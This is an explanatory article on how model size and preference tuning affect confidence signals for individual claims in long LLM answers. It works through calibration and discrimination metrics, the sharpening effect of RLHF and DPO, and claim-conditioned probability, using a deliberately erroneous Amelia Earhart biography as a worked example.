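# How Model Size and Preference Tuning Affect Confidence Signals for Generated Claims

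## Claims, confidence signals and how they are tested

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one. Such a model can write a page of biography or medical explanation in the same assured tone throughout, though usually some of the statements are false. Researchers have looked for confidence signals, which are numbers computed from the model's own behaviour that should be higher for true statements than for false ones. The usual candidates are the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers, and the model's answer when asked whether a statement is true.

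Developers keep making models larger and, after the initial training, train them further to follow instructions and give answers people like. Either change could make a confidence signal better or worse. Testing this requires a way to score individual statements within a long answer and a clear definition of "better".

### From a biography to labelled claims

Suppose a small model receives the prompt "Tell me a bio of Amelia Earhart" and writes this:

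> Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897, in Wichita, Kansas. In 1932 she flew alone across the Atlantic in a Lockheed Electra and landed in Paris. Harry Manning was the navigator on her last flight.

No real model wrote it, and the errors are deliberate. Earhart came from Atchison, not Wichita. She crossed the Atlantic in a Lockheed Vega and landed in a field in Northern Ireland. Her last navigator was Fred Noonan.

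A single grade for the whole biography would hide all of this, and so would a grade for each sentence, since the opening sentence contains three true statements and a false one. Such mixed sentences are common. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by ChatGPT into short statements, each carrying one piece of information. Sentences contained 4.4 of these statements on average, and about 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A claim is a statement of this kind, which is self-contained and can be judged true or false. The Earhart biography contains eight claims.

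To label the claims, Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and paid freelancers to mark every claim in the generated biographies as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. This cost about $4 per biography, so later studies mostly use another language model instead. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses GPT-4o both to split answers into claims and to check them against evidence from Wikipedia and Google Search. In a manual check of 30 samples, this pipeline had an error rate of 6.4%. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, gets about 25 claims per answer, and excludes subjective ones ("she was an inspiration") because nobody can verify them.

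The labels are not fully reliable, and "not supported" does not necessarily mean "false". The fact-checking program in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) marks a claim as unsupported whenever it finds no evidence on Wikipedia, so a true but obscure fact counts against the model. Wrong labels also limit how well any signal can score, since even a perfect signal would disagree with them. The share of supported claims measures only precision, so a model that writes three safe sentences and stops will do well on it.

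### Three signals for one claim

Take the false claim that Earhart landed in Paris, and look first at its token probability. Under a model, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Products shrink as texts get longer, so researchers average the logarithms instead. For a claim with tokens y₁ to yₘ and a prompt x:

average log-probability = (1/m) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

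Suppose a claim reads "She landed in Paris" and its four words have probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The average logarithm is −0.38, which converts back to a score of 0.68 per token. If a rarer verb with probability 0.05 replaces "landed", the score drops to 0.38, although the claim has not changed. Token probability reflects doubt about wording as well as doubt about facts. A refinement called claim-conditioned probability is meant to remove the doubt about wording.

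Measuring confidence is also difficult in practice because the sentence "She landed in Paris" never appeared in the biography. A model wrote it later, under a different prompt, while splitting the text into claims. Goren and colleagues therefore feed each finished claim back into the model and record the probabilities it assigns. They describe the result as a proxy for the model's confidence in the original text.

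Sampling agreement needs no access to probabilities. The researcher runs the same prompt K more times with some randomness switched on and counts the new biographies that support the claim:

agreement = (number of samples that support the claim) / K

If seven of ten extra biographies state that Earhart landed in Paris, that claim scores 0.7. Researchers usually use a second model to determine whether a biography supports the claim. Bouchard and colleagues use a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another, and average its probabilities rather than its yes-or-no outputs.

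Samples that don't mention a claim are hard to score. Suppose three of the ten samples give Earhart's birth date as July 24, 1897, one gives another date, and six give none. The score is 3/10 if omissions count as lack of support, or 3/4 if they are excluded. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tests both formulas, which can give quite different results for the same model. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they scatter, also belongs to this family.

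All of these methods assume that the spread of a model's answers matches its uncertainty about the world, an assumption that Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) spell out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. The two need not match. For example, if a model puts Earhart in Paris ten times out of ten, that false claim gets a perfect score.

Self-judgement is the most direct approach. The researcher shows the model the claim, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

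P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

With 0.60 on "True" and 0.20 on "False", the Paris claim gets 0.75. The model can also state its confidence as a number, say 8 out of 10. Small choices in the set-up matter, such as whether the question presents the claim alone or with the topic. *SeSE* (2025) also distinguishes asking for stated confidence after all the claims have been extracted from asking during extraction. Stated confidence has the advantage of working on models that reveal only text. However, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that it mixes up whether the model is internally uncertain with whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately.

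The methods also differ in running time. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, self-judgement took 30 minutes for 500 answers, and sampling agreement with 20 extra samples took 1.3 hours.

### Calibration and discrimination

Once every claim has a label and a score, the scores can be tested for two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that 70% of claims scored 0.7 are true. They discriminate if true claims tend to score higher than false ones, whatever the exact values.

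The table gives made-up agreement scores for the eight Earhart claims, based on ten extra samples. The last column moves the scores closer to 1 using the rule "new score = 0.8 + 0.2 × old score".

| Claim | True? | Agreement | Stretched score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was an aviator | yes | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| She was American | yes | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| She landed in Paris | no | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| She flew alone across the Atlantic in 1932 | yes | 0.6 | 0.92 |
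| She made that flight in a Lockheed Electra | no | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| She was born on July 24, 1897 | yes | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| She was born in Wichita | no | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Harry Manning was her last navigator | no | 0.1 | 0.82 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts claims into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true − mean confidence|

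Splitting the agreement scores at 0.5 gives two groups of four claims. The upper group's scores average 0.75, and three of its claims are true. The lower group's scores average 0.25, and one of its claims is true. In each group the average score equals the fraction of true claims, so ECE is zero. The stretched scores average 0.90, but only half the claims are true, so their ECE is 0.40.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct item has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half a win. Four true and four false claims make 16 true-false pairs. The aviator and nationality claims outscore all four false claims, the Atlantic claim outscores three, and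 the birth date outscores two. That is 13 wins out of 16, or an AUROC of 0.81. Stretching the scores keeps the claims in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.81, as it would under any rescaling that preserves the order.

If all eight claims instead get the score 0.5, the share that are true, they fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, and ECE is again zero. But every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Matta and colleagues prove that a constant score equal to overall accuracy is always perfectly calibrated but carries no information about any particular claim.

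The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (scoreᵢ − truthᵢ)²

The Brier score, for which lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that on average a forecaster does best by reporting the real probabilities. It rewards both calibration and separation. In the example, it is 0.175 for the agreement scores, 0.25 for the constant and 0.38 for the stretched scores. The constant therefore scores better than the stretched signal, even though, of the two, only the stretched signal can help anyone find the errors. That matters a good deal when a signal has been through further training. A researcher with some labelled claims can undo a stretch, in this case by subtracting 0.8 and dividing by 0.2, but cannot recover a ranking from a constant.

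Researchers disagree about whether calibration or AUROC should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer calibration for deployment, because a user who reads "90% sure" needs such claims to be correct about 90% of the time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because models often misjudge the scale of stated confidence, and because agreement between samples moves in coarse steps set by the number of samples. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes a further problem with token scores, which is that ECE treats a score as a probability of being correct, and a token score need not be one. An average probability per token of 0.68, for example, does not mean that the claim has a 68% chance of being true. AUROC is the better place to start when testing whether training has damaged a signal, and ECE then shows whether the scores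 can be read as probabilities of being correct.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal bins instead of two, each of the eight agreement scores falls in its own bin, and ECE rises from zero to 0.35 on the same data. The effect is smaller in real studies, which have thousands of claims, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that the choice of bins can still change which method scores best.

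Developers rarely publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Training stages and model size

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its fully open Olmo 3 model family on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been separately trained as an assistant.

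Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and applies the same prediction loss to example dialogues, which the model learns to imitate. Preference tuning then makes the model more likely to produce answers that people, or a model used in their place, rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that receive a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

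Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the final answer to, for instance, a mathematics problem and rewards the model if it is correct. Sarfati and colleagues note that this is a problem for calibration, because a reward based only on correctness is the same for a confident error as for a cautious wrong guess.

Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and its developers released a checkpoint after each stage. Researchers can use such checkpoints to identify which stage caused a change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used them to study how two models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and found that a change in these judgments happened during SFT. This isn't possible for every model family. Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, has no public base version. Base training can also include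 instruction data, as Olmo 3's developers deliberately mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into its late part.

A "larger" model nearly always means one with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, than another model in the same family. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares Llama 3 Instruct at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and also compares sizes within the Mistral and Qwen2 families. Models in the same family may differ in more than size. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 got twice as many tokens as the 7-billion-parameter version in the stage that trains it to handle long documents.

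Comparing a small model with a large one at the same training stage shows the effect of size, while comparing a base model with its tuned version at the same size shows the effect of tuning. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model can't separate the two effects, because both size and tuning differ. The Llama 3 comparison includes only tuned models, so it can't show how tuning changed them.

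Answer length also matters. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the Tülu 3 models from base through SFT, DPO and RLVR while keeping answers to about 3.2 tokens. This isolates the effect of tuning, but only on answers far shorter than a biography.

Confidence signals are harder to compare across models on long answers, because each model writes its own claims. Suppose a larger model produces the same Earhart biography with the same scores, but leaves out the false claims about Wichita and Harry Manning. It is more accurate, with four of its six claims true, but its AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.63 because the two missing errors were the easy ones to catch.

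## How preference tuning reshapes a model's probabilities

Pretraining and preference tuning set different targets for a model's probabilities. In pretraining, the loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation appears in text. Preference tuning scores whole responses, and the average score is highest when the model always produces the top-scoring one.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses a biased coin to explain the difference between describing probabilities and choosing the best answer. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, an accurate description gives heads a probability of 70%. But a player who wins a point for each correct call should call heads every time. A language model that has learned to play this game well puts all its probability on "heads", so its probabilities no longer describe the coin.

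### Why prediction training favours calibration

The pretraining loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Take all the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, and suppose the favourite is right on only 60% of them. The loss on these questions can come down without the model learning any new facts. Multiply the probability of the favourite by 6/7, which brings it to 60%, and multiply everything else by 4/3 so that the total stays at 1. The average loss per question then changes by

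0.6 · ln(7/6) − 0.4 · ln(4/3) = 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

Lowering the confidence raises the loss slightly on the questions where the model's favourite answer was right and reduces it by more on the others. Going below 60% would raise the overall loss again. For a model that is right 80% of the time when 70% confident, raising the confidence reduces the loss. A gap between confidence and accuracy thus means that a simple adjustment could still reduce the loss, and long training on a prediction loss ought to leave few such gaps.

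In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single token, such as "B", so the argument applies directly to next-token probabilities. Open questions are harder because answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", are different strings with different probabilities. The pretraining loss depends only on the strings, so it isn't obvious that a model trained this way should be calibrated about meanings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation of why it might be and prove part of it.

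They begin by grouping answers. A function B, in practice a second language model or a simple text-matching program, assigns every possible answer z to a question x to a class such as "Paris" or "Rome". The probability of a class is the total probability of the answers in it:

P(class k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all answers z with B(x, z) = k

Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely class. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% semantic confidence, the most likely class is correct 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the class probabilities by sampling, since nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers. Their estimate of semantic confidence is therefore the sampling agreement of the model's most common answer.

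The proven part of the argument generalises the 70/60 correction. It covers every rule that scales the probability of all answers in the top class by a common factor, which depends on the semantic confidence, and then rescales the rest. A model is locally loss-optimal with respect to these rules if none of them can lower its loss. The theorem states that this is equivalent to perfect semantic calibration. An approximate version also holds, in which a small calibration error goes with a small possible improvement in the loss. Both versions apply to any system that assigns probabilities to strings, whether or not it is a neural network.

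To apply the theorem to real models, Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvements of this kind to make. This is much weaker than assuming that a model is as good as it could be, and it is plausible because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often care only about the error rate and keep training while the held-out loss gets worse, which may be why some image classifiers are badly overconfident. The assumption remains a conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker statements.

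The correction counts as easy only if the network has a running estimate, starting before it writes anything, of how likely its own answer is to land in the top class. It needs this estimate because it writes one token at a time. To make Paris-type answers less likely overall, it has to adjust the very first token, and an answer that starts with "The" could still belong to any class. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates, a small circuit can turn the original next-token probabilities into the corrected ones. Whether training would find that circuit is unproved. The model doesn't need to know the correct answer, because the estimate concerns only what the model is going to answer.

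If the account is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer a question directly. The account doesn't imply the same for models tuned on rewards or preferences, because the theorem assumes a prediction loss. It also doesn't cover models that reason in writing before answering, because they usually can't predict what answer their reasoning will reach.

### Tests on short answers

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT models), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics). Five examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase or in a full sentence. For mathematics questions,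 a third answer style, chain-of-thought, had the model write out its reasoning first. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the size of the largest group with how often it was correct, using a smoothed version of ECE.

Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often don't publish training details, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error for these models. Earlier multiple-choice studies had found that base models become better calibrated as they grow, so the effect of size seems to depend on the kind of confidence being measured.

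A small model's confidence can be calibrated but still less useful than a large model's, because the small model may assign low confidence to most of its claims and get most of them wrong.

The tuned models did much worse. Many were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 on direct answers, while their tuned versions had errors of about 0.5 when answering in a sentence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports worse calibration after instruction tuning, with an average rise in expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.1%.

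Chain-of-thought reasoning disrupted calibration even without tuning. The same three Qwen3 base models had calibration errors of 0.20 to 0.23 when they reasoned before answering. Base models that reason tend to be underconfident. On a GSM8K problem, the most common final answer is almost always correct, but it may have only a modest lead because many sampled chains go wrong in different ways. Tuned models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

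To check the proposed mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to output a final answer to a GSM8K problem at once, with the same distribution as the model's own sampled answers. The models were well calibrated where the add-on succeeded and poorly calibrated where it did badly, which was in the chain-of-thought settings and when the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in sentences. The 0.5-billion result is a small exception to the finding that size doesn't matter. This correlation fits the theory, but it comes from only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, and other explanations could also fit.

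These comparisons between base and tuned models don't show which training stage harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory suggests this result, since SFT keeps the prediction loss and DPO does not. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that SFT produces calibrated confidence, while both reinforcement learning and DPO produce overconfidence.

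However, one 7-billion-parameter lineage is weak evidence for a general rule about SFT. A prediction loss pulls the model towards the distribution of its training examples, and SFT examples are not a random sample of text. Wagner and Abend point out that if the examples are themselves best guesses, a model that imitates them perfectly will put all its probability on the best guess. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT has no built-in tendency to make outputs too uniform or too varied, and that the direction of the error depends on the model and the dataset. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the problem to reinforcement learning in the 2025 version of their abstract, but more cautiously to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general in the conference version.

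### What preference tuning aims for

The theory above explains why preference tuning might break calibration, but not how. Working out which probabilities preference tuning pushes a model toward helps explain this.

Let π_ref be the model before preference tuning, π the model after it, and r(x, y) the reward for giving response y to prompt x. The standard form of RLHF looks for the π that maximises

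(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities become more different. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model would do best by always giving the highest-scoring response.

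Since r = β · log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

−β · Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ], summed over all responses y

The product in the denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it to get a proper distribution π*. The objective is now

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

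Tuning can't change the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

DPO aims at the same optimum. The formula is easiest to read as a statement about the odds between two responses a and b, because Z(x) cancels:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) × exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β)

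Preference tuning does not necessarily make a model's confidence in facts less reliable. Suppose two biographies of Amelia Earhart are identical except that one gives her birthplace as Atchison and the other as Wichita, and the model before tuning favours Atchison by 70 to 30. A rater who doesn't look up the fact will score them equally, so the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at 70 to 30. If the model was calibrated on claims like this one before tuning, it remains calibrated on them afterward.

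Small differences in reward can have large effects, though. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. This helps when the reward favours the true claim, but any other preference built into the reward, such as one for confident wording, changes the odds in the same way.

Even a reward for correctness alone can make a model overconfident. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and take many questions on which the model correctly gives 70% to its favourite answer and 30% to the only alternative. If the model can't tell which questions its favourite gets wrong, the best policy treats them all alike. The favourite earns an average reward of 0.7 and the alternative 0.3. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by e⁴, so the favourite's probability rises from 70% to 99.2%, although it is still right only 70% of the time. As in Wagner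 and Abend's coin example, this happens even when the people or programs that give the rewards are unbiased.

### A preference for typical text

Human preferences may add a bias of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, as psychological research on familiarity and ease of reading would lead one to expect. They use the probability of a response under the base model as a measure of how typical it is, and split the reward into its real usefulness and a bonus for typicality:

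r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Putting this into the optimum turns the bonus into an extra power of π_ref:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally useful responses, probability is proportional to π_ref raised to the power γ. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and likely responses gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones. For these equally useful responses, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature, which makes a model's sampling less random.

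The main test of this idea uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and found that the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase in typicality of one standard deviation raised the odds of being judged more helpful by 42% to 47%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

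*Verbalized Sampling* also tests five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. This is weaker evidence, because a base model may also give higher probability to better responses. The HelpSteer comparison rules out differences in rated correctness, but typical text may also be clearer or better organised, and raters could reasonably reward that. A reward that rises with typicality sharpens the model's distribution whatever the raters' reasons.

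### What sharpening does to confidence

The table shows how the probability of the model's most likely answer changes when γ is 4. In each row, all the answers are equally useful to the rater, and each answer has only one wording.

| Competing answers before tuning | Favourite before | Favourite after |
|---|---|---|
| one with 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.9998 |
| one with 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.967 |
| one with 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
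| ten with 0.05 each | 0.50 | 0.999 |

For the 0.70 favourite, the new probability is 0.7⁴ / (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.2401 / 0.2482 = 0.967. If the original probabilities were calibrated, answers with a confidence of 0.967 are right 70% of the time. Over equal numbers of questions like those in the first two rows, ECE rises from zero to 0.18. But the 0.90 favourite still ranks above the 0.70 one, so a threshold can separate them, and AUROC is unchanged. If γ is known to be 4, the original probabilities can be recovered by taking the fourth root of the odds. Recovering them from samples is harder, since ten draws on the second question would all give the same answer about 72% of the time.

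Sharpening preserves the ranking of questions by the probability of their top answer if every question has exactly two possible answers, but it can change the ranking if there are more. In the last two rows of the table, the 0.50 favourite starts below the 0.55 one and ends up far above it, because its alternatives are many weak answers, which the fourth power reduces to almost nothing. After tuning, the model will therefore look nearly certain on a question where it has one leading guess and many weak alternatives, but not on one where two answers are close. Sharpening still preserves the order of answers within a single question, but AUROC depends on comparisons between questions.

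Differences in wording can change which answer is most likely, even within one question, because the power applies to each complete response and not to each meaning. Suppose a true answer has a total probability of 0.6, split evenly among three wordings, while a false answer has 0.4 and only one wording. At γ = 4, the true answer's share falls to 3 · 0.2⁴ / (3 · 0.2⁴ + 0.4⁴), or about 0.16, so the false answer becomes the more likely one. In principle, sharpening can therefore damage discrimination as well as calibration, and the two-answer example shows the mildest form of sharpening.

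### How far the formula reaches

The power of 4 is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues measured α using the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.19, the formula gives γ = 4. But if raters respond to the average, then among 50-token responses the bonus is 50 times smaller and γ is only 1.06, which would move a probability of 0.70 to 0.71. The HelpSteer data are decent evidence that the bias exists, but they don't show how much it sharpens a real model's probabilities.

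Real tuning doesn't apply the same power everywhere either. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of next-token predictions, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on its own chat responses and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Some of that gap could come from the kind of text. But when the model was given answers to the same 20 prompts written by itself and four other models, its entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers, and lower still when they appeared in the assistant's turn of the conversation. The base model's entropy was almost the same on the Instruct model's text as on the other models' text.

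This extra confidence on self-written text was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it appeared after SFT, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to text outside that turn, and RLVR increased it further. SFT therefore affects this signal, even though the Mistral comparison suggests that it is neutral for calibration on short answers.

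These entropies cover all tokens, including style and grammar, so they don't directly measure confidence in facts. But they matter for anyone who scores claims by feeding them back into the model, as Goren and colleagues do, because tuning may sharpen the probabilities for such a claim more or less than those for the sentence in the original answer.

Model families also differ. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option in multiple-choice questions, but Mistral's models were an exception. They also sampled longer responses to science and mathematics questions, with average lengths from 286 to 2,403 tokens depending on the dataset, and found that agreement on the final answer was well calibrated in tuned models. This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues,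 who found miscalibration in tuned models and with chain-of-thought. The choice of measure may partly explain the difference, because the main comparison by Müller and colleagues uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even when the confidence scores are on the wrong scale.

Even those long responses count as one answer each, because only the conclusion is graded. The account by Nakkiran and colleagues concerns only the most likely answer to a question, so it doesn't guarantee that a claim appearing in three of ten samples is true 30% of the time. It also requires questions that resemble the pretraining data. They expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, where a model that matches its training text may repeat the misconception.

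The theory fits biographies even less well. To be calibrated on each claim this way, a model would need to estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to mention Atchison, the Lockheed Vega and every other detail. Even then, the prediction loss would only match those probabilities to how often real biographies contain each claim. That frequency can differ from the probability that the claim is true, since many true facts about Earhart are missing from most biographies of her and a popular error could appear in quite a few.

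## What token probabilities still reveal after tuning

Preference tuning can make a model's token probabilities much higher than its accuracy, but they may still rank true claims above false ones. Most of the evidence for this comes from multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Claims in a biography are harder to score, with or without tuning, because the probability of a word in running text depends on much more than whether the fact is right.

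### Three kinds of doubt in one number

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three reasons why a model may spread its probability over several next words. It may be about to give either of two facts, such as a person's year of graduation or their field of study. It may be choosing between wordings, such as "art" and "painting". Or it may be about to name the field of study but assign similar probabilities to "painting", "acting" and "sculpture". A low probability suggests a factual error only in this last case.

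A valid answer can have a very low probability simply because the model could have chosen many others. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a month and day", and every answer was valid. When the prompt stressed that the month and day should be random, GPT-4.1's answers had an average probability of 0.028, compared with 0.36 without that emphasis. For the coin, both models answered "heads" every time with a probability of almost exactly 1. A model writing a biography has less freedom than it does with these prompts, but it still chooses which fact comes next, and its token probabilities reflect that choice.

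### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to isolate uncertainty about the fact a claim states. For each word in the claim, the method substitutes each of the ten most likely candidates for that position. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, then compares each new version with the original. Candidates that entail the original count as having the same meaning, those that contradict it count as rival answers, and the method ignores neutral ones because they are about something else.

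CCP(word) = Σ P(candidates with the same meaning) / Σ P(candidates with the same meaning or a contradictory one)

This example uses a true claim about Amelia Earhart, that she was born in 1897, and a false one, that she landed in Paris. The probabilities are invented.

| Text so far | Word written | Contradictory candidates | Neutral candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earhart was born in | 1897 (0.40) | 1898 (0.05) | Atchison (0.30), Kansas (0.22) |
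| She landed in | Paris (0.50) | Ireland (0.35) | May (0.10) |

The false "Paris" has a higher raw probability than the true "1897". But most of the probability given to alternatives to "1897" is on places, which would have made a different claim. The CCP of "1897" is 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89, while that of "Paris" is 0.50 / 0.85 = 0.59, so the true claim ranks higher by CCP.

Doubt about wording drops out in the numerator. Suppose "landed" has a probability of 0.50, "arrived" has 0.30 and the contradictory "crashed" has 0.05. The first two mean the same here, so the CCP of "landed" is 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94. Function words such as "she" and "in" automatically get 1. The score of a claim is the product over its words, which for the Paris claim is 0.94 × 0.59, or about 0.55. (Fadeeva and colleagues subtract this from 1 to get an uncertainty score.)

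The probabilities come from the original biography, so there is no need to feed a rewritten claim back into the model. Instead, another language model matches each claim to the words that express it. This matching failed for about 5% of the claims from Vicuna 13B, one of the models tested.

CCP compares candidates one position at a time, so an early mistake can make later words look reliable. If the biography has already placed the landing in "the French capital", the word "Paris" will follow with near certainty. CCP also doesn't undo the sharpening that preference tuning can cause. Raising all the candidate probabilities in the table to the fourth power would increase CCP from 0.59 to 0.81 for "Paris" and from 0.89 to 0.9998 for "1897". "Paris" would still score lower than "1897", but the scores would no longer show how doubtful the landing place was.

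To test the method, Fadeeva and colleagues had four models write English biographies of 100 famous people, each up to 256 tokens long. They labelled the claims with the automatic version of FActScore, which checks them against Wikipedia. The table gives AUROC for CCP and for the product of the word probabilities.

| Model | Claims supported | Plain probability | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71.1% | 0.59 | 0.66 |
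| Vicuna 13B | 78.2% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Jais 13B | 84.3% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.4% | 0.54 | 0.58 |

CCP raised every model's score by 0.04 to 0.07. Averaging the log-probabilities over the words of a claim, the usual correction for length, did slightly worse than simply multiplying the probabilities. Even the CCP scores are modest, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo they are not far above chance.

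Part of the weakness comes from errors in the automatic labels. Two annotators checked 100 of Vicuna's claims by hand and found that the automatic labels were right for only 77.2% of them. On these claims, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 against the human labels and 0.74 against the automatic ones, though 100 claims is a small sample.

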